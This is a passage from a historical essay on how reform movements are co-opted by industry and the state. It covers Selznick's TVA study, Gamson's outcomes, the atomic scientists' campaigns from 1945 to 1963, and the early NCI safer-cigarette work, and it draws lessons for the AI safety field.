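# How reform-minded technology movements were absorbed by industry and the state, and what this suggests for AI safety

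## What co-optation means and how to recognise it

Co-optation happens when an established organisation takes in a challenger's people, words or ideas while the challenger's original goals fall away or change. The American sociologist Philip Selznick gave the term its modern meaning in the 1940s, in a study of a government agency, and later writers extended it to protest groups and professional reformers. It may also describe something that has happened several times in the history of technology. Scientists and enthusiasts arrive with long-term goals and a plan for reaching them. They win money, office or recognition from the incumbents, the companies, agencies and professions that already hold money or authority in the field. The technology then develops in ways that suit the incumbents. People have told the histories of the atomic scientists after 1945, space settlement and nanotechnology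 in roughly this way.

Critics now tell this story about AI safety, the research and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. In 2005 the field consisted of a few people in small non-profits and one university institute. By the end of 2023 the leading AI companies employed safety teams, and the British and American governments had announced institutes to test advanced models. Whether that growth amounts to influence or absorption depends partly on the facts and partly on the definition of co-optation, on which scholars do not fully agree.

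### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) examined how working through local institutions affected the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). Congress had created the TVA in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and develop a poor farming region across parts of seven southern states. Its directors spoke of "grass-roots" administration, meaning that the agency would work through the valley's existing institutions rather than try to run everything itself. By Selznick's definition, an organisation co-opts when it absorbs new elements into its leadership or policy-making as a means of "averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz, 1964, *Philip Selznick*).

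Selznick separated formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation shares the appearance of power. The TVA worked with county farmers' associations that helped to run its fertiliser trials. The members gained duties and some local standing, while the agency gained legitimacy and a good deal of free labour and kept control of the important decisions. In informal co-optation, the organisation gives up some power itself, usually without announcing it, to a group strong enough to harm it. The TVA left its agricultural programme largely to the state agricultural colleges and their networks of farm advisers, which had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. In return the TVA gained powerful allies, but it was also drawn into their disputes. Its agricultural staff sided against the federal agency that helped tenants and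 poor farmers, and the TVA gave up its early policy of buying a wide belt of land around its reservoirs for public use.

The TVA was the reformer in this case, and it also did the co-opting. It took in the incumbents of southern agriculture, and its own aims drifted towards theirs. In most later writing, the incumbent absorbs the challenger and the challenger loses. Both directions matter for technology movements, since reformers can join an established organisation or found their own and then let in investors and customers.

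Selznick's reading of the TVA, the case that gave co-optation its name, is disputed. Betz reports that many critics accused Selznick of reifying the organisation, or treating it as a thing with needs of its own. *Power Plays*, a later historical reanalysis, follows the agency from its origins as a First World War munitions plant to its growth into the largest electric utility in the United States, and gives the decisive role to New Deal conflicts, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". If that is right, the TVA's direction depended more on who won particular fights than on any organisational need for stability.

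### Gamson's four outcomes

William Gamson, another American sociologist, looked at co-optation from the challenger's side. In *Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he studied 53 American groups that had challenged the established order between 1800 and 1945. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) reviews the book and the long debate it started. Gamson measured success in two ways. A group won acceptance if its antagonists came to treat it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". It won new advantages if the people it acted for gained something during the challenge or its aftermath. Combining the two measures gives four possible outcomes.

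| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **No acceptance** | Preemption | Collapse |

Suppose that people who live downstream of a dye works form an association and demand that the company stop emptying its waste into the river. If the company negotiates with the association and builds a treatment plant, that is a full response. If it builds the plant but refuses to meet the association, perhaps to weaken the campaign, that is preemption. If it gives the association two seats on a river advisory panel and thanks it in the annual report, but keeps polluting the river, that is co-optation. If it ignores the association, which then breaks up, and the pollution continues, that is collapse.

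Most of Gamson's groups won either both acceptance and new advantages or neither, so pure co-optation was fairly rare in his sample. That is some reason to ask for good evidence before applying the label. But his groups were American and from before 1945, and many were trade unions, so they may not tell us much about physicists or programmers.

Accounts differ on how bad the two seats on the panel are. Gamson counted acceptance on its own as one form of success, as Goldstone (2004) notes. Holdo and Bengtsson, in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, describe a harsher view, in which co-opting contenders means making them work with you while giving them no new advantages. The contenders then stop looking independent, lose their legitimacy and cease to matter politically. The disagreement is partly about when to judge the outcome. In its second year, the dye-works dispute looks like co-optation. If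 the association uses its seats to get a treatment plant in the sixth year, the same seats look like a first step. Gamson's critics complained that his static design took too little account of time.

They also disagreed about causes. Gamson had found that groups did better with a single demand, a centralised organisation and no factions. In 1979, Steedly and Foley applied more sophisticated statistics to the same data. Their results supported some of this, but the strongest factor was whether a group sought to displace its opponents. Groups that did not were more likely to succeed. A year later, Jack Goldstone reanalysed the data and found that organisation and tactics had no effect on success. He proposed that broad national crises explained it. Giugni describes this as the strongest threat to Gamson's results. It also matters for claims of co-optation, because if a movement joins the government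 during a war scare and its goals change, the cause may be the war scare rather than co-optation.

### Coy and Hedeen's four stages

Gamson's grid records the outcome of a challenge but not the process that led to it. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005) describes one such process, based on the history of community mediation in the United States. That movement arose in the late 1970s among people who found the courts expensive, slow and unresponsive to the needs of individuals and neighbourhoods. They wanted trained volunteers to help neighbours settle their own disputes. Many advocates also valued social justice, empowerment and local control over how people resolve conflicts. Over the next quarter of a century, the movement grew steadily closer to the court system it had set out to replace.

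The model has four stages, each with several steps, and in outline it runs as follows.

1. *Early engagement.* Activists identify a problem and offer a remedy. Officials with troubles of their own, such as crowded court lists, see a use for it and begin to work with them.
2. *Appropriation.* The officials take up the movement's language and techniques. "Mediation" becomes something that a courthouse offers.
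3. *Assimilation.* The courts draw in the movement's people and programmes, and the goals start to change. A centre that lives on court referrals and court money has good reason to care about how many cases it clears.
4. *Regulation.* The state sets standards for who may mediate and how. Activists then have to respond, whether by complying, by resisting or by starting again outside.

This sequence can unfold without anyone acting in bad faith. A judge who sends a quarrel about a fence to the local mediation centre is doing what the centre's organisers hoped judges would do. The movement's language also spreads before the goals change, so at the second stage the movement can seem to be winning, both to its members and to everyone else.

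Coy and Hedeen built the model from one movement and suggest only that scholars of other movements may find it useful "in whole or in part". A stage model can also make each step look like the cause of the next. A movement that reached the second stage and then got most of what it wanted would fit the first half of the sequence as well as one that was co-opted.

### What co-optation is not

Several other things resemble co-optation from the outside, and the dye works can help to separate them.

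Regulatory capture means that regulation comes to serve the regulated industry rather than the public, through that industry's influence. The economist George Stigler made the best-known case for this idea in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors. If the river inspectors write permits that suit the dye works and keep a cleaner rival from opening, they have been captured. This could happen even in a place that never had a residents' association, because capture happens to a regulator, whereas co-optation happens to a challenger. The two can occur together when a company uses a challenger's arguments to get the rules it wants, which is what some critics allege about AI legislation.

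Goal displacement, in which an organisation comes to pursue its own survival or growth instead of its founding purpose, can happen without an incumbent. The residents' association hires staff who need salaries, and after ten years it gives more attention to the annual fundraising dinner than to the river. Robert Michels described this in European socialist parties in 1911, and Selznick drew on his work. Goal displacement can overlap with co-optation. *Missing in Action* (2015), an essay on Selznick's place in the theory of institutions, stresses his interest in how different interest groups deflect an organisation's goals. In the TVA, the need to survive and pressure from the farm lobby combined to deflect the agency's goals.

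In a compromise, the challengers give up part of what they want in order to get the rest, and they can say what they traded. For example, residents might drop a lawsuit against a polluting company in return for the company halving its discharge. In *Power Games*, Holdo distinguishes co-optation from what he calls conditional cooperation. He argues that even elites who care only about keeping power will sometimes choose to cooperate, because cooperation brings them legitimacy and co-optation does not. A movement that knows this can use it to bargain. Holdo's argument is a good reason not to assume that a powerful organisation that invites its critics in must be trying to neutralise them.

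Reformers may also join an industry because their movement succeeded, since people who win an argument are often hired by those they persuaded. If an association campaigns to make a company clean up a river, and the river is now clean, it hardly matters that the association's best chemist works for the company. A list of who moved where therefore cannot show whether a movement was co-opted without some account of what happened to its goal.

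### The objection from authenticity

Some scholars would prefer to drop the concept of co-optation, because saying that an incumbent co-opted a movement seems to imply that the co-opted members betrayed an earlier, authentic version of it. Guevara Fino (2025), in *The inner struggle*, reports the complaint that the term judges activists morally, using categories that have little to do with their own experience of politics. These critics choose to keep morality and politics separate.

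Community mediation shows why they have a point. In *Ideological Production*, Harrington and Merry studied the movement's structure and observed mediators in local programmes. They found three competing projects: delivering a dispute-resolution service, transforming society, and helping participants grow personally. A mediation centre that clears cases for the county court has more or less fulfilled the first project but betrayed the second. Anyone who calls this co-optation is taking a side in an old argument within the movement, perhaps without noticing.

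Guevara Fino replies that activists themselves experience co-optation in moral terms, so an analyst who ignores morality misses part of the subject. He instead proposes the idea of moral authenticity, the importance that people place on acting like the type of person they aspire to be. This seems right about activists, and it explains why the accusation of co-optation hurts. It helps historians less, because a physicist may feel that he betrayed himself while his goals advanced, and a founder may feel no conflict while hers disappear. It is safer to compare the outcome with what particular people asked for at a particular date, and to leave open which of them were the real movement.

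### Four questions to ask of a case

The accounts above suggest a test in four parts.

1. What did the movement ask for at the start?
2. Who later controlled its money, its access to decisions and the definitions of its main terms?
3. What survived of the original goal?
4. What else could explain the change?

Documents from the time are the best evidence of a movement's opening demands, because people who have changed their views tend to remember having always held their current ones. If the founders disagreed, there may be two or three baselines, and the same case can count as co-optation by one and success by another.

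Control of money and access is fairly easy to trace, but control of definitions is harder to see and may matter as much. Once a court defines a successful mediation as one that ends in a settlement, a centre that aims to empower the parties can do its work well and still fail by the court's measure.

Rival explanations probably deserve the most work, because people stop looking once they have a satisfying story of co-optation. The technology may not have worked. A foreign threat may have changed priorities both inside and outside the movement. The movement may have disbanded after getting much of what it wanted. Or its members may have changed their minds for good reasons, which is the hardest possibility to judge. It helps to know whether they changed their minds before or after the money arrived, and whether people with nothing to gain found the same reasons convincing. Often the records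 will not settle this, and some cases will give a clear answer to only two or three of the questions.

### What AI safety asked for at the start

Early advocates of AI safety also had more than one agenda. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. Within a few years he came to think that such a machine would probably be disastrous unless its designers first worked out how to give it goals compatible with human welfare, and the institute turned to that problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, argued for holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he warned against a race between rival developers and proposed that anyone who built such a machine should do so for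 the benefit of all humanity. The strong agenda was to work out how to control such a machine before building it, and to avoid a race in the meantime. A milder agenda appeared in January 2015 in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Thousands of people signed it, many of them AI researchers. It called for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial as they became more capable, but not for a slowdown. A company could adopt this agenda by hiring some researchers, while the strong one might require it to stop development.

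## The atomic scientists and the nuclear weapons state, 1945 to 1963

Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb tried to control it before anyone had used it. In the summer of 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill and Roosevelt and urged talks with the Soviet Union about the bomb, because he expected an arms race once Moscow had one too. Churchill was so alarmed at the idea of scientists talking to Russians that he suggested confining Bohr. In June 1945 seven scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the Manhattan Project, sent the Secretary of War a warning that became known as the Franck Report. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race inevitable, and proposed demonstrating the bomb to the United Nations instead. According to von Hippel's *Not just Oppenheimer* (2024), the government then asked four senior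 scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, whether a demonstration could end the war. They replied that they could not think of one that would.

This split between senior advisers and their juniors lasted for years. The advisers answered officials' questions, while many of their younger colleagues wanted a say in what the questions were. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the younger scientists formed associations at Chicago, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and elsewhere. According to the science writer Daniel Garisto, they argued for civilian control of atomic energy, secrecy rules that would not cripple research, and international control of atomic weapons. Their slogan was "No secret; no defense; world control!" They reasoned that physicists in other countries could work out the principles of the bomb, so there was no lasting secret to protect. They also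 believed that nothing could stop an atomic attack, so only an agreement among nations would make anyone safe.

International control was therefore the main goal, and the other two were partly means to it. It was also the goal the scientists least knew how to pursue, as Drueding (2004) observes in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*.

### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

The scientists' first fight was over domestic law. On 3 October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the War Department had drafted. It would have set up a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy, given them power over almost any research involving nuclear fission, and let them keep secret whatever they chose. The bill neither required nor barred officers in the top posts, so Drueding points out that it was not an open bid for military rule. But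 the scientists had spent the war under army security rules, and many of them thought the bill would make those rules permanent. It also made no allowance for a future international agreement. One Oak Ridge physicist said that a foreign scientist reading it would conclude that the Americans were preparing to bomb his country.

Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence endorsed the bill in a telegram they signed on 11 October. Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist, wrote to a colleague that his confidence in these leaders was shaken, and guessed that someone had duped them. Scientists' trust in the advisers depended a good deal on where they had worked during the war. At Chicago and Oak Ridge, where the army had kept each group's work separate, scientists opposed the bill immediately. Those at Los Alamos took longer to decide, because Oppenheimer had won them the right to discuss their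 work freely within the site, and they were loyal to him.

By the end of the month, representatives of the laboratories had gone to Washington and founded a national body, the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. Only six of its 23 delegates that November were 35 or older. The scientists dined with politicians, briefed senators several times a week and got Congress to reopen its hearings. President Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival one that kept atomic energy out of military hands. In under three months, a group of young physicists with a volunteer-staffed office had beaten the War Department. They were helped by the bomb being new and astonishing, and by congressmen's eagerness to meet the people who had made it.

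### What the Atomic Energy Act granted and what it kept

McMahon's bill became law in August 1946, after a spy scandal that February had led Congress to stiffen its secrecy provisions. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred control from the army to an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time commissioners, whom the President appointed and the Senate confirmed. The commission owned all fissionable material in the country and nearly every plant that could produce it. It had a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians, and it had to support outside research, including medical and industrial work. Congress also left room for the movement's main goal by providing that any later treaty on atomic energy would override conflicting parts of the law.

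All this came second to what the law called "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". A Military Liaison Committee could advise on anything it considered military. If it disliked a decision, it could appeal to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, who could take the matter to the President. An officer of the armed forces ran the commission's Division of Military Application. The commission could make bombs as long as the President consented at least once a year. "Restricted data" covered nearly everything about making weapons or the material for them, unless the commission chose to release it. Nobody could work for the commission, or see such data under one of its contracts, until the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had investigated their "character, associations, and loyalty". The scientists had protested against the prison terms in the May-Johnson bill,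 which by Drueding's account went up to thirty years, but the law they helped to pass allowed the death penalty for giving away restricted data with intent to injure the United States.

The movement therefore achieved most of its first aim but little of its second. The civilians it had put in charge oversaw a rapid build-up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) puts the number of atomic bombs at fewer than 20 in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Declassified US government figures show about 28,000 American warheads in 1963. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the armed forces rather than civilians held nearly every weapon from Eisenhower's presidency onwards, although they still needed presidential authority to use one.

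Under the Act, the President decided each year how much fissionable material to produce, so it would be unfair to blame the commissioners for these totals. The movement had not asked for a limit in domestic law, because it was relying on an international agreement to make the bombs unnecessary.

### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

For a few months in 1946 that agreement was official American policy. In January the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official. The committee took advice from a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who had helped run the Tennessee Valley Authority in the years that Selznick studied. Oppenheimer was the main drafter. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) presented the plan in March and became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

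The consultants believed that inspection alone would not work, because a country could run a reactor for electricity, pass every inspection, and later turn the same materials and skills to bombs. They proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own the world's uranium mines and carry out every dangerous step itself. Countries could still run power stations on fuel that the authority supplied. The authority's plants would be spread across several countries, so that no single country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages. The consultants wrongly assumed that fuel could be "denatured" to make it useless for weapons. Even so, Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the consultants thought the plan could work, and no other kind of weapon attracted proposals of this sort in the 1940s.

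Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies, to represent the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch was unwilling to simply deliver someone else's plan, and he changed it before presenting it in June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with his own plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
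| **Uranium mining and refining** | The international authority owns and runs it | Largely left to private industry, under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| **Early steps** | Set up the authority, then transfer American facilities in stages | Survey raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union | Destroy all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| **If a country cheats** | Plants in several countries keep a rough balance | Swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack, with no Security Council veto | Each country punishes violations under its own laws, and the veto stays |

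Baruch and Gromyko argued mostly about the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think it was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction against a great power was war, and a UN vote would neither start nor prevent one. The survey mattered more, because the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and facilities before the United States gave up anything important. The Americans could then have withdrawn and lost little. Gromyko's plan had the same fault in reverse, since it required the United States to disarm first and trust the Soviet Union afterwards. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

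This was arguably co-optation. The government took a plan that scientists had helped to write, gave it to a businessman who made it harder for Moscow to accept, and kept using the language of international control. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda.

But the Soviet government was doing the same, and it had its own reasons to refuse. Stalin had started a bomb programme in 1943 and gave it far higher priority after Hiroshima. Documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They also warn that historians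 know much less about the Soviet side than the American one, and nobody put the original plan to Stalin. Still, that plan would have let a foreign body own mines and plants on Soviet soil while the United States kept its bombs for the time being, and it is hard to picture Stalin agreeing to that, whoever presented it. The Cold War therefore explains the failure of international control better than co-optation does, although Baruch's changes made it easier for Moscow to refuse.

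### Advisers, contracts and clearances

The Cold War explains less about what happened to the scientists themselves, some of whom changed their minds. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* draws on a 1962 book by the political scientist Robert Gilpin, who sorted the scientists into three schools. The first still put international control first. The second accepted that the United States needed atomic weapons to contain the Soviet Union but wanted limits on them. The third, which included Lawrence and the physicist Edward Teller, believed the arms race would continue until the political conflict behind it ended, and that the United States had to stay ahead until then. Oppenheimer moved from the first school towards the second. In September 1947 he still called the proposals for international control sound, but told the National War College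 that Soviet-American hostility was destroying the basis for them.

He changed his mind after becoming a government adviser, which is a reason to doubt that the change was honest. But the UN talks had also failed by then, and the same disillusionment was spreading among scientists in the federation who held no official post. This suggests that the evidence, and not only the influence of colleagues, changed people's minds.

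Scientists also depended on the government for money. The Act required the commission to fund research through contracts and loans, and the commission and the armed forces soon became the main funders of American academic physics. A physicist could avoid weapons work altogether, but might have to give up the best equipment and many of the most interesting problems.

Others lost their access. From 1947, Drueding reports, scientists who had been active in the movement or in left-wing causes had growing trouble getting security clearances. The best known was Edward Condon, a physicist who had briefly been second in command at Los Alamos and now headed the National Bureau of Standards. The House Committee on Un-American Activities accused him of associating with spies. It never proved anything, but the suspicion followed him for the rest of his career. The movement also began to police itself.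 In the summer of 1946 its National Committee for Atomic Information dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher, and FBI files suggest that it did so to remove any possible communist influence. Members received internal memos instructing them to keep political opinions clearly apart from scientific facts, as the movement's critics had roughly wanted all along.

By 1950 financial and political troubles had nearly shut the movement down. That year Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to passing the design of the Nagasaki bomb to the Soviet Union, and the FBI watched arms control advocates even more closely. The federation declined until 1970. Repression was only part of the cause. Von Hippel notes that the scientists' influence had faded earlier, when the public lost interest and most of them went back to research and teaching.

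The advisers who stayed inside government faced the greatest challenge to their influence in 1949. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times more powerful than the Hiroshima weapon. Members hoped that restraint would show that the United States sincerely wanted to end the arms race. Teller and Lawrence lobbied for the bomb, and in January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable weapon in November 1955.

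The committee's position was close to what Selznick called formal co-optation. Its members had rank, secret briefings and $50 for each day's work, but no power over the weapons decision that mattered most to them. But presidents often overrule advisers, and Truman was also siding with other eminent physicists.

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, citing his past communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-man board heard the case in private in April and May 1954. Teller testified that he would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and in June the commissioners upheld the decision by four votes to one. The majority of the commissioners based their ruling on his character and associations, two of the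 three tests in the 1946 Act. The scientists had fought for both the Act and the civilian commission, which now used the Act to bar one of the country's best-known scientists from classified work. In 2022 the US energy secretary vacated the ruling, calling the process flawed.

Oppenheimer was excluded rather than co-opted, but his exclusion probably made it easier to co-opt others, because scientists who still had clearances now knew how they might lose them. He was also an odd person to make an example of, because he had believed in working from the inside. He had supported the May-Johnson bill and tried to quiet the young scientists who opposed it.

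### The test ban and its limits

In March 1954, a few weeks before the hearing, the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. Fallout drifted over the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and a Japanese fishing boat. The boat's crew came home with severe radiation sickness, and one of them died. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, calculated that such tests released far more radioactivity than the American government had admitted. *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023) credits his findings with increasing public anger. In St. Louis, volunteers collected 320,000 baby teeth. Researchers found that the teeth contained strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions that the body takes up much as it does calcium.

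Scientists now had a cause that any parent could understand. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling began an appeal for an end to nuclear testing. Two thousand American scientists signed within two weeks, and the total reached 11,000 worldwide within months. That year Rotblat and the philosopher Bertrand Russell started the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists could talk frankly as individuals. A Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling in 1960 and asked whether communists had helped with his petition. In Moscow, Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, told Khrushchev that most of the planned large tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev rejected the advice, saying he would be a jellyfish if he listened to people like Sakharov.

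In 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions everywhere except underground. The treaty is the clearest success of organised scientists in this period, but it is hard to tell how much they contributed to it. Gronlund credits Pugwash with laying the groundwork. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both governments, and if Goldstone is right that national crises decide whether challengers succeed, the crisis deserves most of the credit. In Gamson's terms, Pauling's campaign looks closer to preemption than to co-optation, because the government granted part of what he wanted while treating him as a suspect.

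The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The United States kept testing underground until 1992 and held more tests after signing the treaty than before. Once fallout was less of a worry, most of the public stopped paying attention. Scientists won other limits later. In 1968 Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and Richard Garwin, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, published a well-known article criticising missile defence. It helped bring about a 1972 treaty that, with a later protocol, limited each superpower to one site with 100 interceptors. A 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. The United States signed a complete test ban in 1996, but the Senate has never approved it.

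The historian Benjamin Wilson doubts that men like Bethe and Garwin restrained the weapons establishment. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he argues that they belonged to it. Many of the scientists who advised on arms control also worked for weapons contractors, often without the public knowing. Their central idea was "strategic stability", a situation in which neither side has a reason to strike first because the other could always strike back. Wilson finds that they applied the idea flexibly to justify policies they favoured for other reasons, and that they consistently recommended more weapons research. They dismissed disarmament as utopian. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), an essay on Wilson's book of the same name, retells the book's account of how Bethe and Garwin submitted a draft to *Scientific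 American* in favour of the missile defence system, and the editors steered them into opposing it.

Wilson's findings are the strongest evidence of co-optation in this case, because they concern money, access and the meaning of a key term. The treaties fit Wilson's reading fairly well, since they stopped particular tests and deployments while research continued under all of them. The advisers argued that nobody could verify disarmament and that the first country to rearm would gain a dangerous advantage. This argument suited the weapons laboratories, but Wilson's evidence about who paid the advisers does not show that it was wrong. Gronlund and von Hippel, who rate the scientists' influence much higher, took part in later campaigns themselves and have their own reasons to think that such work is effective. The insiders may have obtained real but marginal limits on the arms race while helping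 to make the rest of it respectable.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from this history. It finds the history more useful as a source of concepts and warnings, and as proof that governments have taken radical ideas seriously before, than as a template. Zaidi, a historian, and Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI, think that governments consider proposals as ambitious as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan when a technology is spectacular and international politics is already in upheaval. In 1946 they did so for about six months. Several of the works in Hatz's review treat the Baruch plan as a warning that a rival will not sign an agreement that appears to lock in the leader's advantage. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, notes that Soviet spies got into Los Alamos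 despite its wartime security. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety research until the last moment in the hope that a secret lead will give them time.

Nuclear weapons and advanced AI also both depend on physical inputs that can be hard to obtain. Making a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, and training an advanced AI system takes large numbers of specialised chips, which few countries can supply. Klyman and Piliero argue in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that the important similarities end there. A country can run a power reactor without the steps that make bomb material, whereas the same AI model may help one user to design a drug and another to design a poison. Once a developer has released a model, anyone can copy it. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that inspectors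 know roughly how much plutonium makes a bomb, but nobody can say with similar confidence how much computing power makes a dangerous AI. Hiroshima had already shown people in Washington that the bomb was dangerous by the time the atomic scientists went there, and AI has had no comparable event.

The largest difference for co-optation is who owns the technology. The atomic scientists faced a single owner, the American state, which controlled the plants and the secrets and could end a career by withdrawing a clearance. Most advanced AI is built by private companies, which also employ many of the people who warn about it. The state can still pressure these companies, as the Pentagon's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic showed in early 2026. An AI researcher who falls out with one company can usually join another or start one, an option Oppenheimer did not have. But even with a monopoly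 in 1946, the American government did not hold back for long, and a company that depends on investors and customers may have less freedom to hold back.

Wilson has a hunch that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential advisers of the kind he studied, but says it may take a future historian to find out. Matias, who works on technology policy and is not a historian, goes further and compares "safety" and "alignment" in AI with "stability" in the Cold War, as words that insiders can define to suit themselves. He acknowledges that his own position is also partly a financial argument, since he wants people in government, universities, non-profits and auditing firms to have stable jobs providing independent evidence on AI safety.

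## The search for a safer cigarette, 1964 to 2006

Unlike the atomic scientists, whose technology belonged to the state, public-health scientists in the 1960s faced one that private companies were already selling to about half the men in the United States. In January 1964 a committee advising the Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesman on health, concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Many scientists who accepted this conclusion then looked for a less dangerous cigarette, some of them working with cigarette companies.

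### Why scientists wanted a less dangerous cigarette

The idea of a safer cigarette was reasonable, given what researchers knew. Animals exposed to more tar, the sticky residue of condensed smoke, developed more tumours, and people who smoked more cigarettes a day had a higher risk of disease. As Hatsukami and Carroll explain in *Tobacco Harm Reduction* (2020), scientists took these findings to mean that a cigarette with less tar would do less harm. It might also help people who could not stop smoking, since they could still change brands.

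Health officials and researchers had high hopes that smoking could be made safer. Kozlowski and Abrams (2016), in *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health*, recall that the Surgeon General and the president of the American Medical Association advised people who would not give up tobacco to switch to cigars or pipes. The well-known lung cancer researcher Ernst Wynder told *Life* magazine that the technology that had put a man on the moon could produce a safer cigarette. In 1966 federal health officials declared that, according to most of the evidence, cigarettes with less tar and nicotine would do less harm. The Public Health Service (1981) still quoted that judgement fifteen years later, though with some added warnings.

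The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising, changed its position too. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Clearing the Smoke* (2001), the FTC told companies in 1955 not to advertise tar levels without scientific proof that the difference between brands mattered to the body. Companies could still advertise taste, so they turned to words such as "mild", "light" and "smooth", which suggested safety without reminding smokers of cancer. In 1967 the FTC began measuring tar and nicotine itself so that smokers could compare brands.

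### The Tobacco Working Group

The federal National Cancer Institute (NCI) started its own work on the problem at about the same time. Its Smoking and Health Program ran from 1967 to 1980, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *'Safer smoking' debates need to be informed by history, warn health experts*. Scientists from government, universities and the tobacco companies met informally from 1968 as the Tobacco Working Group. In February 1973 the group received a formal charter to find ways to develop a less hazardous cigarette.

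The fullest description of the Tobacco Working Group's work is in SourceWatch's *NCI Tobacco Working Group*, a wiki entry. An anti-smoking foundation once paid for the wiki's tobacco pages. The companies sent their senior research executives to the group. Over several years it examined more than 150 cigarette variations, mainly by painting condensed smoke on the skin of mice and looking for tumours.

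The institute invited the companies for practical reasons. Company scientists knew how paper, filters and tobacco blends changed the smoke, and few academic researchers did. The institute also needed the companies' cooperation, because it could not order them to make and sell whatever cigarette the group recommended.

But these scientists' employers had a large stake in the results. According to SourceWatch, some of them tried to stop the group from stating outright that cigarettes were harmful, and to keep any changes voluntary. The industry's own research body, the Council for Tobacco Research, rejected the group's main test. Its research director, Robert Hockett, testified at a congressional hearing in October 1978 that the council's scientific board had consistently questioned whether painting tar on mice was relevant to human lung cancer (House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations,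 *Cigarette Smoking and Health Update 1978*, 1979). The companies could therefore help to design a cigarette that did well in mouse tests while denying that those tests were evidence against the cigarettes they were already selling.

The group's best-known advocate was Gio Gori, the NCI official who directed its research. In September 1978 he and a colleague published "Toward Less Hazardous Cigarettes" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. By then the government was putting more effort into getting people to quit. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, had announced a campaign against smoking, and the share of men who smoked had fallen from 50 to 39 per cent in fourteen years. The NCI disbanded the group. According to SourceWatch, Gori later did research for the tobacco industry.

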